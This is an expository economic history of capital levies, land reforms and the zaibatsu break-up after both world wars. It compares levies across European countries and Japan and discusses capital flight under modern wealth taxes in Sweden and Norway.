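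The government noticed the problem and in February 1946 halved the time people had to pay. In June 1947 it added a 25 per cent surcharge, which taxpayers called the "fifth quarter". It also offered a 1.5 per cent discount for each quarter that someone paid early, but prices were rising roughly 10 per cent a quarter, so people did much better by waiting to pay. A government that expects inflation has to either collect quickly or tie the instalments to prices.

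The companies' part of the levy avoided some of this. Listed companies with more than five million francs of capital owed 5 per cent, and they could pay in their own shares. A company that issued new shares to pay the levy gave the state about one share in twenty and kept all its cash and machinery. The existing shareholders bore the cost because they owned a smaller part of the company. They could deduct 5 per cent of the value of their shares from their own wealth levy, so they were not charged twice.

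About 1,300 companies filed returns and paid 15.4 billion francs, slightly more than half of it in shares. The state did not want to sell so many shares at once, so it set up a company, the Société nationale d'investissement, to hold and manage them. Inflation could not erode the shares as it eroded debts in francs, but their value depended on how well the businesses did. The company levy was only about 12 per cent of the total, so the state acquired small stakes in many firms and no obvious control over any of them.

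### Why France and West Germany ended up so far apart

The German rate was higher and the payments lasted longer, but O'Donovan thinks circumstances mattered as well. In France, a lot of wealth had passed through the black market, and the tax office had to build its records from scratch. West Germany already had an annual wealth tax, and by the time its levy began, prices were fairly stable and the economy was growing fast. The German money also went to people who could see what it was for, whereas the French money went into the general budget, except for the 1947 surcharge, which was reserved for reconstruction.

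We cannot tell from two cases which of these differences mattered most, and the differences are connected. For instance, the German levy could run for thirty years because the money was sound, and it could wait until 1952 because the currency reform had already fixed a reference date. Britain, a third case, came out of the war with heavy debts and a working tax system. An official inquiry concluded that the country would do better to borrow at low interest than to pay off debt with a levy, and the government relied on ordinary taxes. So governments may have levied capital after 1945 partly because they could not easily raise money in other ways.

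### Belgium and the Netherlands

Belgium's levy was part of its fight against inflation. In October 1945, a year after the freeze, parliament passed three special taxes to pay off the bonds that had replaced much of the blocked money. The first took 5 per cent of everyone's wealth above the exempt amount. The second took 95 per cent of exceptional wartime profits, and the third took all the profits from supplying the Germans. Companies apparently had to pay the first tax in shares.

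The three taxes raised 47.2 billion francs, or 31 per cent of national income in 1945, though the government had expected 63 billion. As in France, the simplest tax with the lowest rate raised the most, with the 5 per cent levy bringing in 31.9 billion. The tax on supplying the enemy raised only 2.7 billion, despite its rate of 100 per cent.

The levy's effect on prices, which had already soared before parliament passed it, is harder to judge. It took between 1.2 and 4.2 per cent of national income every year until 1951, but that helps against inflation only if the state doesn't spend the money. The freeze probably did more to hold down prices, and the levy made it easier to keep the promise to repay the bonds.

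The Dutch taxed war gains more successfully than any other country. In 1946 they introduced a tax on the growth of people's fortunes, and in 1947 they added a levy of 4 to 20 per cent on wealth itself. The tax on gains started at 50 per cent from the first guilder and rose to 70 per cent on large gains. Anyone who could not prove that a gain was legitimate paid 90 per cent. This put the burden of proof on the taxpayer, whereas the French system gave many standard deductions to people who could not prove anything.

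About 65 per cent of the Dutch revenue came from gains, compared with around 20 per cent in France. Brassac has not yet established why, and the steeper rates are as plausible an explanation as the rule on proof. The two Dutch taxes raised 3.2 billion guilders, less than two-thirds of what the government expected, but they took in 15.4 per cent of national income in 1948 alone. The yearly shares add up to about 22 per cent of a year's income, nearly all of it paid within three years. The same sum for West Germany is 29 per cent on Brassac's figures, or about 18 per cent with the higher estimate of German income. The Dutch levies may therefore have been as heavy as the Lastenausgleich, although their top rate on wealth was much lower.

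### Japan

Japan's levy of 1946–47 fell almost entirely on the richest 2 or 3 per cent of families. It raised more than 10 per cent of national income in the year the government collected it, which was more than the French levy raised in all its years together. The American occupiers imposed it, and few people seem to have evaded it.

The deposit freeze of 1946 would have helped with that. Savers cannot move money in a frozen account abroad or into gold before the tax office has counted it, and the bank already has a record of who owns it. People who owe a large bill also still have a balance to pay it from, whereas French taxpayers could spend their money and wait for inflation to shrink what they owed. But a freeze does nothing about land, houses or family businesses, whose value owners can understate to the tax office.

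O'Donovan mentions in a note that Japan had an unusual rule for these. Owners declared what their property was worth, and the government could buy anything at the declared price if it thought the figure was too low. Suppose a house is worth 100 and the levy is 20 per cent. An owner who declares 60 saves 8 in tax but loses 40 if the government buys the house. Underdeclaring pays only if she thinks the chance of a purchase is below one in five.

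The rule spares officials the job of valuing every house, but it works less well at high rates. With a levy of 70 per cent, the same lie saves 28, and the owner would risk it unless she expected the government to buy in at least seven cases out of ten. The government also needs the cash to buy, and owners must believe it will. O'Donovan does not say how often Japan used the power, so it isn't clear whether the threat kept owners honest or whether there were few enough families for officials to check them one by one.

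## Transferring land and company shares to new owners

After 1945, Japan's richest families had to give up rented farmland to their tenants and company shares to a government commission, in addition to paying the capital levy. South Korea and Taiwan transferred land from landlords to tenants within a few years of Japan and in much the same way, so the three land reforms can be compared.

### The terms of a land transfer

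In a land reform of this kind, the government limits how much land an owner may keep and buys the rest, whether or not the owner wants to sell. It has to set a price, decide whether to pay in cash or in bonds or other securities, and choose who gets the land. It also has to decide whether the new owners may sell, because landlords could otherwise buy the land back from former tenants who needed money.

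*Tillers of Prosperity* (Kitamura, 2022) describes the terms of Japan's land reform, and *Land Reform, Agricultural Productivity, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Kim and Lee, 2025) describes those of Korea's. *Land Reform in Taiwan, 1950-1961* (Kim and Wang, 2024) covers Taiwan, and *A Taste of Communists' Own Medicine* (Chiang, Fan and Hsu, 2025) covers both Taiwan and Japan.

| | Japan, 1947–50 | South Korea, from 1950 | Taiwan, 1953 |
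|---|---|---|---|
| What a landlord could keep | 1 hectare, or nothing if he lived elsewhere | 3 hectares, if his household farmed them | About 3 hectares of average rice land or 6 of dry land |
| Price | 40 times the 1945 rent for rice land, 48 times for dry land | One and a half years' crop | Far below market value |
| Form of payment | Cash, or 30-year bonds at 3.6% | Bonds paid off over five years | Bonds payable in crops, and shares in state firms |
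| Limits on resale | Strict controls from 1952 | No sale or mortgage until paid off | No sale for ten years unless paid off early |
| Share of farmland under tenants | From 46% to 10% | From about 61% to almost none, legally | From 41% to 10% |

Choosing the recipients was easy because the land already had people working on it. Tenants got the fields they had been renting. In each Japanese village, a commission identified the plots to be bought and settled disputes. Its elected members were five tenants, three landlords and two farmers who owned their land, and a few others were appointed. Part-time farmers and day labourers got no land.

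Japan moved about 38 per cent of its farmland in this way. By 1960, South Korean officials had transferred only 62 per cent of the land covered by the law, but landlords had also sold a good deal privately to avoid a forced sale. Taiwan's government first sold public land, most of it confiscated from Japanese owners. A 1953 law then transferred about 139,000 hectares from private landlords to 194,823 households. Together, the two steps covered 24 per cent of the island's farmland.

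### What the landlords got

All three governments paid for the land, but so little that the purchase was partly a confiscation. Before the Korean reform, a tenant usually handed over half his crop, so a field yielding 100 sacks of rice a year brought the landlord 50. Under the law he received the value of 150 sacks in five annual payments of 30. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the field was worth 500 sacks to him and the payments were worth about 114.

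He probably ended up with much less than that. The government paid late because of the Korean War, and high inflation meanwhile reduced the value of the bonds, according to a note on K-Developedia, a website about Korean economic development.

Japan set the price of land at 40 years' rent, but inflation removed most of its value. Officials used 1945 rents, in yen, and by Chiang and colleagues' figures, consumer prices rose about sevenfold in 1946 and doubled in 1947. By the end of 1947, 40 years' rent bought roughly what three years' rent had bought two years earlier. Kitamura puts the average payment, including a bonus, at about 980 yen for a tenth of a hectare of rice land. A landlord who had to sell three hectares got some 29,000 yen, less than a third of what an industrial worker earned in 1950. Tenants gained as much from inflation as landlords lost. They could spread their payments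 over thirty years, but most had finished within a year or two.

In Taiwan the bonds were claims on future harvests, so inflation could not wipe them out. Landlords lost mostly because the price was low. Chiang and colleagues estimate that tenants paid about 32 per cent of the land's value. Landlords also received shares in state-owned industrial companies. Chiang and colleagues think the government overvalued the shares and bonds when it issued them, whereas Kim and Wang call them undervalued. Both may be describing the same problem, since there was no public market and ordinary holders found it hard to sell at anything near the official price. Local elites soon got hold of the shares. After 1954 people who had been prominent before the war, not the compensated landlords, dominated the companies' boards.

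### Harvests, machines and incomes

The economic case for giving land to tenants resembles the case for cutting a debt. Suppose fertiliser costs 10 and adds 15 to the harvest. A tenant who hands over half the crop would gain only 7.5, so he does not buy it. If he owned the field, he would keep all 15 and buy the fertiliser. Economists call this lost output Marshallian inefficiency, after Alfred Marshall. The larger it is before a land reform, the more the reform can add to output.

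Kim and Lee looked for this gain in South Korea by comparing counties. In counties where the share of land farmed by tenants in the 1930s was 10 percentage points higher, rice yields grew about 5 points more between 1933 and 1960. School enrolment also rose slightly more in those counties, though the result for primary schools is weak. Using a model of the rural economy, they estimated that the reform raised output per hectare by 9 per cent nationwide.

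The two results don't fit together well. If the county pattern held for the whole country, where tenants had farmed about 61 per cent of the land, yields would have risen by around a third. But the counties with many tenants may have caught up for other reasons during those 27 years, which included two wars. The 9 per cent seems the safer figure, though it depends on the assumption that tenants gave up half their crop. When Kim and Lee assumed that tenants kept 80 per cent, they found that the reform lowered output, because the three-hectare ceiling stopped the best farmers from expanding and there was little inefficiency left to remove.

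Taiwan is a useful test of this because its tenants mostly paid a fixed amount of rice. They already kept whatever they grew beyond that, so owning the field gave them little extra reason to buy fertiliser. Kim and Wang studied the 1953 law by comparing townships that had a lot of land in estates just above the three-hectare ceiling with townships that had more of it just below. Estates of 3.5 and 2.5 hectares were probably much alike before the reform, but only the larger ones lost land. Rice yields rose no faster where the law redistributed more land. Median farm size fell by an estimated 0.3 hectares in the average township, from about 0.5. That drop is suspiciously large for a law that gave tenants the fields they already worked, and the estimate may be imprecise. In townships where the law redistributed more land, women moved from farming into factory work. Kim and Wang think this may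 be because the farms had become too small to support everyone.

The earlier sale of public land did raise yields, but it explains at most a sixth of the growth in Taiwan's rice yields between 1950 and 1961. Much of that land had belonged to Japanese sugar companies, and their state-owned successor had kept the farmers growing cane. Once the farmers owned the land, they planted a second crop of rice. So the gain came largely from letting farmers choose their crop, which the government could have done without transferring ownership.

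The Japanese evidence is the most disputed. Ramseyer (2012), a Harvard law professor, found in *The Fable of Land Reform* that productivity grew most slowly in the areas where the most land changed hands. In a later article with the same title, Ramseyer (2015) suggests this was because local landlords had used leases to finance farmers whom banks knew nothing about, so removing the landlords also removed a source of credit. But the slow growth may have had unrelated causes. Landlords tended to own good land, which may have had less room for improvement.

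Kitamura reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about credit and machines. When cheap power tillers came on the market in the late 1950s, farmers bought many more of them in towns where more of the land had passed to owner-farmers. More young people left those towns for the cities, and farm incomes rose. The effect was stronger where more farmers belonged to agricultural cooperatives, by then their main lenders. Kitamura suggests that owners, unlike tenants, could pledge their fields as security. Ramseyer and Kitamura could both be right about different years, if the loss of landlords' money hurt farmers until the cooperatives replaced it.

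In Kitamura's growth model, bringing more machinery into farming produced a gain of about 1 per cent of output per worker a year. In 1965 this was worth 327 billion yen, nearly as much as the government had spent on the whole reform. But the model compares the post-war economy with one in which pre-war barriers to investing in farms never fell, and some of those barriers would surely have fallen anyway.

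Older studies are similarly divided. Kawano, in *Economic Significance of the Land Reform in Japan*, found that the reform raised farmers' spending and encouraged long-term investment. Kawagoe (1999), in *Agricultural land reform in postwar Japan*, accepts that rural living standards may have improved but doubts that the reform caused farming to grow. Fertiliser, scarce during the war, was available again, and farmers may have known more about how to use it.

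*Redistributive Land Reforms, Agricultural Productivity, and Structural Change* (Mitra, Shifa and colleagues, 2026) uses the most comprehensive worldwide dataset so far and finds that such reforms reduced output per hectare and machinery use. The damage was worse where governments redistributed land repeatedly. This is the credibility problem again, since a farmer who expects to lose his field has little reason to improve it. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan each carried out one large programme and then protected the new titles, so they may have avoided this problem.

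These reforms appear to have made former tenants much better off at the landlords' expense, with an effect on harvests somewhere between slightly harmful and moderately beneficial. Taiwan's rice yields rose by more than 40 per cent in eleven years, but the transfer of land from private landlords seems to have contributed almost nothing to that increase.

### How the new owners voted

American officials promoted these reforms partly to keep farmers from turning to communism. Chiang and colleagues tested whether this worked in Japan, using election results from about 6,400 villages and towns. In an average place, 49 per cent of households received land. Where the share was 25 percentage points higher, the two main right-wing parties did about 1.5 points better in the 1955 election, after allowing for how each place had voted in 1947, and the Socialists did about 1.5 points worse.

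At that rate, the reform accounts for roughly 3 of the 13 points that the right gained between the two elections. Another method in the same paper, which predicts how much land the reform transferred from the amount of flat land in a district, gives an effect about four times as large. Flat districts probably differed from hilly ones in many other ways, so the smaller figure is easier to believe.

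Gratitude does not explain the shift well, because a Socialist prime minister held office while much of the land was changing hands. Chiang and colleagues think instead that people who had just acquired property wanted stability. In Taiwan, the ruling Nationalist Party did better in the 1970s where more tenants had received land and worse where more landlords had lost it. No opposition party could legally compete in those elections, so the votes are limited evidence of Taiwanese opinion. In surveys, though, people in the areas with the most redistribution were also more hostile to opposition groups.

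### Taking over the zaibatsu

Japan's zaibatsu were business groups in which a family-owned holding company controlled banks, mines and factories. The four largest were Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda. On 8 October 1946, members of the Holding Company Liquidation Commission, a Japanese body that carried out Occupation orders, went to the Mitsui and Mitsubishi head offices in Tokyo and took 46 sealed boxes to a bank under armed guard. The boxes held certificates for 1.25 billion yen of shares and bonds.

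Ericson's *The Wealth of Zaibatsu Owner Families* reports that by late 1947 the commission had taken the shares owned by 83 holding companies. The government also ordered 56 members of ten families to hand over the securities they held personally, worth 1.2 billion yen. About half of these went to pay the capital levy, and the commission took the rest to sell.

The families' compensation worked differently from the landlords'. The Japanese government's ordinance for the commission limited payment to what the commission received for the shares, after costs, so it did not depend on a price formula that inflation could make absurd. But the ordinance provided for payment in government bonds, and SCAP, the Occupation headquarters, specified ten-year bonds, which would have paid 3 per cent interest and which the families could not have sold or borrowed against.

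The commission objected. Noda Iwajirō, its executive commissioner, asked how the families were supposed to eat and argued that American taxpayers would end up supporting them. In June 1947 the government changed the ordinance to allow payment in cash. Historians have usually written that the families received the bonds, but Noda wrote in his memoir that the commission made sure to pay them in cash. His account deserves some caution, because one of the families whose shares he had sold, the Ōkuras, later hired him as president of their hotel business.

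Even so, the cash was worth less to the families than its face value. It was held in bank accounts that they could draw on only with the commission's signature, and three-fifths of the withdrawals the commission approved up to March 1950 were for taxes. Ericson estimates that the Mitsui families received nearly 1.2 billion yen for holding-company shares with a paid-up value of about 630 million, whereas the Yasudas received 90 million for shares with a paid-up value of 145 million. Between the end of 1945 and the end of 1950, the net assets of the 56 people fell by 17 per cent in nominal terms and 97 per cent in real terms.

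Ericson argues that the families were far from ruined, and that the capital levy was the truly confiscatory measure. By his rough figures, they owned 308 times as much taxable wealth as an ordinary Japanese person before the levy and 47 times as much after it. This reasonably corrects textbooks that describe them as nearly impoverished. But the 97 per cent also matters, because holding a payment in a blocked account during rapid inflation takes most of an owner's wealth, regardless of the measure's legal name.

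The Occupation authorities also wanted the families out of management. The Japanese government's *Law for Termination of the Zaibatsu Family Control* (1948) forced 2,798 appointed officers to resign and barred close relatives of the 56 from senior posts in the companies for ten years. The restrictions on the 56 themselves lasted only until July 1951, when the authorities cancelled their designation.

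### Who bought the shares

The commission offered shares first to a company's employees, and then to people living near its factories and branches. Brokers could then take shares to resell to the public, and the commission auctioned the rest. By March 1950 it had sold shares with a paid-up value of more than 4 billion yen. Employees had bought 39 per cent of them, and brokers and bidders at auction about a quarter each.

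Unlike tenants, employees seem to have paid close to full price. Edward Welsh, the American in charge of breaking up the combines, told a reporter in 1949 that sale prices rarely differed much from what the former owners thought the shares were worth. The American press was accusing him of robbing the families, so he had reason to say this. If he was right, employees had put scarce savings into shares of the company they already depended on for their wages, and it made sense to sell them.

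Ōkura Kishichirō lost a hotel and golf resort in the break-up but later bought it back from its employees, who had bought most of the shares. When a scrap-iron dealer from Kyushu tried to buy them out, they sold to Ōkura instead. This is a single case, and most families did not recover their companies this way. Descendants of the Mitsubishi and Yasuda founders still held senior posts in Japanese business in the 1990s, but as managers rather than owners of a group.

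The groups came back in another form. Hirai (1997) describes how Mitsubishi's holding company tried to keep control during its own liquidation by informally continuing the old committees of senior managers. This failed because the operating companies had become independent. Their managers soon began to worry that outsiders could buy up a company whose shares were scattered among thousands of people. Many companies secretly bought their own shares, although the law prohibited it. After the Occupation ended in 1952, former zaibatsu companies regrouped, largely by buying shares in one another.

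Cross-shareholding of this kind does not need a controlling family. Suppose ten companies each buy 3 per cent of the other nine. Friendly companies then hold 27 per cent of each company's shares, which is usually enough to discourage a takeover, although none of the ten controls any other. The arrangement can also cost the group little. If two companies each issue 100 million yen of new shares and sell them to the other, each gets its money back and gains a loyal shareholder. Japanese law banned pure holding companies until 1997, so the groups could not have rebuilt the old pyramid, but cross-shareholding did not require a holding company.

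The break-up therefore permanently ended family control of the largest groups, one of its main aims. Much of the families' influence passed to managers of friendly companies, and the companies did not end up in the hands of millions of small shareholders.

### Why land stayed spread and shares did not

The pattern of small ownership created by Japan's land reform lasted after the Occupation ended, although observers in Japan had predicted that the landlords would be back as soon as the troops left. The 1952 land law put farmland sales under strict control.

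One explanation is that a farmer who sold his field gave up his living, while an employee who sold his shares still had his job. Owning land also gave a farmer a stronger incentive to work harder than a few shares gave an employee. An owner-farmer whose extra effort added 1,000 yen to the harvest kept all 1,000 yen, while an employee who held a thousandth of his company and added 1,000 yen to its profits could expect about one yen.

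The other explanation is that all three governments restricted the sale of redistributed land, while employees' shares seem to have had no comparable restriction. In Taiwan, too, local elites soon acquired the shares given to landlords, while the tenants who got the landlords' fields could not sell them for ten years. But both the property and the rules differed in each case, so the comparisons cannot show whether people would have kept their shares under a ten-year ban, or whether the tenants would have sold their land without one. A state can also avoid the question by holding the shares itself, as France did with those that companies handed over to pay its 1945 levy, but citizens then have no shares of their own to sell or vote.

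The limits on selling farmland later caused problems. Ouchi, in *The Japanese Land Reform*, credits the reform with making farm households secure and giving them a reason to produce more. By the 1960s, though, factories were drawing people out of the villages, and he thought small, scattered plots were holding back the whole economy. A farmer who wanted to buy out his neighbours faced the same rules that had kept the landlords away. By then small farmers were also a powerful voting group, and they used their votes to shape the farmland rules in their favour.

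## Capital flight, delay and the fear of a second levy

A Japanese landlord could not take his rice fields abroad in 1947, so he had to accept whatever the government paid for them. People who expect a levy on bank deposits, shares or gold can send them out of the country before officials count them. A levy may also drive wealth away after everyone has paid, because owners fear another one.

### What a feared levy costs

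Suppose a government takes 20 per cent of everyone's wealth and promises never to do it again. An owner with 1 million left doubts the promise and puts the chance of another such levy at one in ten each year. Her expected loss is 20,000 a year, equivalent to a yearly wealth tax of 2 per cent. If her wealth earns 5 per cent, that is two-fifths of her return. Her estimate also implies a nearly two-in-three chance of at least one more levy within ten years. If she put the yearly chance at one in a hundred, the expected loss would equal a tax of only 0.2 per cent, and she would probably ignore it.

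A saver can avoid the expected loss of 20,000 a year by saving less, emigrating or keeping her money where officials cannot reach it. The real burden is probably a little more than 2 per cent of her wealth a year, because most people would pay something to avoid the risk of losing 200,000 in a single year.

O'Donovan points out that the first levy makes a second one easier, because the government already has valuation rules, forms and trained staff. Governments once had a similar problem with inflation, because people did not believe they would keep it down before an election. Many solved it by giving independent central banks control of interest rates. O'Donovan finds it hard to imagine an elected government giving up control of its taxes. He also thinks the comparison may exaggerate the danger of a second levy, because voters have often turned against taxes on the rich, and many democracies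 have abolished their wealth taxes in the last forty years.

Eichengreen showed that, in theory, a levy need not harm saving even if nobody can rule out another one. This requires that savers know in advance what kind of event would bring a levy, that outsiders can verify that the event has happened, and that the government cannot cause it. Suppose owners already expect a 20 per cent levy after any great war, and expect such a war about once in fifty years. The expected cost to them is 0.4 per cent a year. When a war comes and the government takes its 20 per cent, owners learn nothing new, so the expected cost of future levies stays the same. Saving falls only if the levy makes owners think another is more likely than they had believed, as the woman with 1 million did.

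The other two conditions stop a government from claiming an emergency whenever it wants money. Donald Trump's late-1990s proposal to pay off the American national debt with a one-off wealth tax would not have met them. Much of that debt had followed the Reagan tax cuts, so O'Donovan thinks owners could reasonably have expected another levy whenever a government overspent. A pandemic fits the conditions much better.

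### Five levies after the First World War

In 1918 the defeated countries, and some of the victors, had huge debts, rising prices and strong socialist parties. At least five of them passed capital levies within about three years. Kędrzyński (2023), in *Modernization of the Fiscal System*, compares several of these and reports what they raised, in some cases converted into sterling at 1929 values:

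| | Law | What the state collected |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | November 1919 | No reliable total, but far below the 20 billion lire it wanted |
| Germany | December 1919 | About 15 billion marks, against 70–90 billion expected |
| Czechoslovakia | April 1920 | About £45 million, or 8 per cent of national income |
| Austria | Mid-1920 | About £3 million |
| Hungary | 1921 | About £15 million |

The German economist Ignaz Jastrow proposed a levy in 1916, when people were still ready to make sacrifices for the war. The government did not pass one until more than a year after the armistice, and it fixed 31 December 1919 as the reference date. Owners therefore had three years of public discussion to move their property, and some sent it abroad. Jastrow eventually appealed for international cooperation to stop them.

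The German levy had rates from 10 to 65 per cent, but people could pay over thirty years, or fifty for farmland, and the law did not tie the payments to prices. The levy started well, bringing in nearly 10 billion marks in 1920, almost a fifth of the government's income, and the government passed another law to speed up collection. Hyperinflation then made the remaining instalments worthless, so owners who paid promptly in 1920 gave up real wealth, while those who waited until 1923 paid almost nothing. Capital flight therefore explains only part of the German failure, and inflation may explain more of it.

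Italy's government produced three versions of its wealth levy in eight months. A draft of September 1919 set a top rate of 40 per cent and made the whole sum due on 1 January 1920, although people could ask to pay in four to eight yearly instalments. A decree in November cut the top rate to 25 per cent and spread payment over thirty years. In April 1920 another decree raised the top rate to 50 per cent and shortened the payment period to ten or twenty years, depending on what the taxpayer owned.

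The reference date was 1 January 1920, according to a minister's answer in the British parliament (Hansard (1920)), so the first draft gave owners more than three months' warning. The statistician Corrado Gini reported that foreigners withdrew most of their property from Italy at the end of 1919. The government then exempted foreigners' deposits in Italian banks, and the money came back almost at once. Italians had fewer ways to avoid the levy, at least on paper, because residents owed it on their foreign shares and on any other property they had acquired abroad since August 1914.

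Gini thought Italy's levy had failed because officials could not value everyone's wealth quickly. People had decades to pay, so they could pay out of income. Gini called the result a simple property tax, and another Italian economist, Luigi Einaudi, called it a super-tax on income. According to Brassac, Eichengreen called it the closest thing to a successful levy in the 1920s but thought it misleading to describe it as a levy on capital.

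Austria and Hungary imposed their levies when money was already moving between the new states. They and their neighbours had all used the Austro-Hungarian crown but replaced it at different times, so holders of old notes could carry them to whichever country offered the best terms. *The Dissolution of the Austro-Hungarian Empire* (1992) describes large flows across the borders, which hurt Hungary, the last to reform. Austria's levy came two years after the economist Joseph Schumpeter had argued for one in print, and O'Donovan says it set off substantial capital flight. In Hungary, large landowners and small farmers joined forces against the levy, and the government soon repealed it.

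### Why Czechoslovakia did better

Czechoslovakia, with about twice Austria's population, collected fifteen times as much. It still raised only 50 to 60 per cent of what the government had expected, because officials struggled to assess the tax and many people could not pay in an unstable economy.

The dates do not fit well with older accounts that credit the speed with which the Czechoslovak government introduced the levy. The law came four or five months after those of Italy and Germany, and owners had at least nine months' notice of the government's plan. On 1 July 1919 a British member of parliament was already asking about a Czechoslovak levy that would start at fortunes of 20,000 crowns and rise to 30 per cent (Hansard (1919)).

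The government had, however, moved fast to record what people owned. Under a law of 25 February 1919, it stamped everyone's banknotes and withheld half of what people handed in, apart from small sums and part of their wages. *Modern Monetary Systems* describes the withheld notes as a forced loan to prepare for the levy. If a trader handed in 100,000 crowns, the state kept 50,000 in an account in his name. If his levy bill later came to 20,000, it would return the other 30,000. Officials also counted all other kinds of wealth, recorded every bank deposit and blocked half of each one, later lowering this to a fifth. They had done all this by the end of August 1919. By the time parliament voted, the tax office had a list of what people owned, and the owners could not easily empty their accounts.

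Exemptions reduced the share of notes withheld to less than 30 per cent, and after Alois Rašín left the finance ministry, his successor put many of the withheld notes back into circulation within months. But Czechoslovakia limited the printing of state notes by law in April 1919 and, unlike Germany, owed no reparations, so its instalments kept more of their value than Germany's.

The levy also had two political advantages. Eichengreen notes that it fell largely on a small German-speaking minority, who could not outvote the majority that wanted it. The government also set the money aside for the one-time costs of founding the state, which made it easier to believe that the levy would not be repeated.

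Kędrzyński observes that the levies with the highest top rates failed worst. Germany's 65 per cent and Italy's 80 per cent on war gains did badly, while Czechoslovakia's 30 per cent on wealth and 40 per cent on gains did better. The comparison covers only a handful of countries, and their currencies behaved very differently, so it is weak evidence about the right rate.

### The dispute over the record

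Eichengreen drew largely on these cases for his rule that democracies delay a levy until capital has escaped. He added that delay lets the emergency that justified the levy fade into the past. His exception was occupied Japan, where later governments' reputations suffered little because an outside power had imposed the levy.

In October 2013 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) summarized the history of these levies in a box in its *Fiscal Monitor*, drawing on Eichengreen. It concluded that the levies had damaged governments' credibility less than one might fear, and that the more notable result was "a simple failure to achieve debt reduction", largely because of delay. Newspapers reported the box as a proposal to tax savers. In a press statement that November, the IMF (2013) replied that the box had only reviewed what others had proposed and tried.

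In his 1959 survey, Robson found a "striking contrast" in how smoothly governments had run the earlier levies and those after 1945. O'Donovan and Brassac both use his survey against Eichengreen, who left out nearly all of the later levies.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to about why levies fail. Robson thought a levy more likely to succeed if it came with a currency reform and controls on moving capital abroad, and the Czechoslovak government had used early versions of both. Economics Observatory, a website where economists answer policy questions, says the controls of the post-war monetary system may have kept wealth from leaving. It also says that opponents had delayed earlier levies but failed to delay those after 1945. That is true of most countries but not of West Germany, where parliament argued for four years. The delay did little harm there because the levy was based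 on wealth held at a past date and money could not easily cross the border.

Delay seems dangerous only while owners can still change what they will owe or move their wealth beyond the tax office's reach. Assessing wealth as of a past date fixes the bill, but an owner can still move abroad with her money, and the state may never collect. Capital controls block such transfers. The German and Italian governments of 1919 had set reference dates that owners could anticipate, and their attempts to keep property in the country failed.

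The evidence does not show how much capital controls mattered. In countries that Germany had occupied, people often took wealth as a sign of collaboration or black-market dealing, which weakened opposition to a levy regardless of the controls. France also had controls, but inflation destroyed most of the value of its levy.

### How often a second levy came

Economics Observatory concludes that credibility is less of a problem in practice than in theory, because taxpayers after both world wars apparently accepted that the levies were exceptional. Italy later gave its taxpayers some reason for doubt by imposing further wealth levies in 1937, to arm for the next war, and in 1947. That is two more levies in the 27 years after its first, or about one every thirteen years, which is close to the one in ten of the opening example. The 1937 levy also failed Eichengreen's conditions, because the government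 itself chose to rearm.

Finland taxed wealth in 1941, after its first war with the Soviet Union, and again in 1945. In 1923 Germany replaced its levy with a yearly wealth tax that lasted until 1996. Poland passed a levy in August 1923 that was to end once it had raised 1 billion Swiss francs, a limit meant to reassure taxpayers. It raised about 40 per cent of that. In 1926, on a commission's advice, the government lowered the target to 407 million francs and replaced the missing 593 million with a permanent low-rate property tax.

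Iceland and Ireland broke smaller promises after the banking crisis of 2008. Iceland brought back a wealth tax in 2009 for three years and kept it for five, and Ireland extended a four-year levy on pension funds by one year. Both dropped the taxes after protests. At their peak these taxes raised about half a per cent of GDP a year, and there is no conclusive evidence that people saved much less because of them. But capital controls would have stopped Icelanders from moving much money abroad during those years, and Irish savers could not easily withdraw their pensions.

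The evidence from after 1945 has the same problem, because the promises of the 1940s were never tested with open borders. Owners may have believed that the levy was a one-off, or they may have doubted it but had nowhere to send their money. The tax office would have seen little flight in either case.

### How many owners leave

Economists have measured flight much more precisely for modern yearly wealth taxes. Those estimates are a poor guide to a levy with a past reference date, because an owner who leaves now can escape next year's wealth tax but not a bill that is already fixed. They are a better guide to flight caused by fear of a second levy, which works much like a yearly tax.

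The most careful study, *Taxing Top Wealth* (Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues, 2024), uses the unexpected repeal in 2006–07 of Sweden's wealth tax, which had taken 1.5 per cent a year of wealth above a threshold. It compares the richest 2 per cent of households, who had been fully exposed to the tax, with households outside the richest 8 per cent, who had not. After the repeal, wealthy people became 30 per cent less likely to leave the country. Two earlier Danish reforms gave similar results.

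The 30 per cent fall was from a low base, because few rich Swedes had been leaving. Jakobsen and colleagues estimate that raising the top rate by one percentage point eventually reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 per cent. If owners responded to the threat in the opening example as they would to a 2 per cent tax they were sure to face, their number would eventually be about 4 per cent lower.

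When an owner who had been paying the tax emigrated, employment in their firms fell by 33 per cent, value added by 34 per cent and tax payments by 51 per cent, mostly because some firms closed. Other Swedish firms absorbed 45 per cent of the closed ones, though, and the workers lost little in pay or employment over time. Across the whole economy, a one-percentage-point rise in the tax reduces employment by 0.02 per cent and value added by 0.1 per cent. These effects are small, considering that the richest 2 per cent control nearly a tenth of Swedish jobs through their private companies.

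The Swedish evidence may not apply elsewhere, because Sweden's tax exempted private businesses in which the taxpayer held more than a quarter of the shares. Many entrepreneurs therefore owed nothing on their largest asset. A tax that included their companies would give them a stronger reason to leave.

### Owners, assets and paper

A factory owner can move abroad and leave the factory where it is, stay at home and send her money abroad, or move nothing and change only what she declares. These responses harm the country in different ways and call for different rules, though public debate tends to treat them all as capital flight.

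Someone who left Sweden still owed wealth tax on whatever she kept there, so she had to move her property as well as herself to escape the tax entirely. But enforcement against non-residents was weak, and tax treaties with other countries left further gaps.

Norway has had the most publicised departures. In 2022 the government raised the top rate of its wealth tax to 1.1 per cent. *Super-rich abandoning Norway at record rate as wealth tax rises slightly* (The Guardian, 2023) cites a Norwegian newspaper's count of more than 30 billionaires and multimillionaires who left that year, more than in the previous thirteen years combined. Finance ministry figures, reported by Bloomberg and quoted by the Center for Freedom and Prosperity, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, show that 82 wealthy people with a combined 46 billion kroner left in 2022 and 2023, more than 70 of them for Switzerland.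 A 1.1 per cent tax on all of that wealth would raise about 500 million kroner a year, and the state also loses other taxes these people paid. The figures do not show how many left because of the wealth tax, since the government had also raised taxes on dividends.

*Norway's lesson for Europe on wealth taxes* (2025), a Reuters analysis published by BNN Bloomberg, concludes that a wealth tax will drive out some millionaires but can still be worth having if it covers enough people. This is consistent with Jakobsen and colleagues' estimates for Sweden, in which migration costs the state 22 cents of each extra dollar that a higher wealth tax would raise if nobody reacted.

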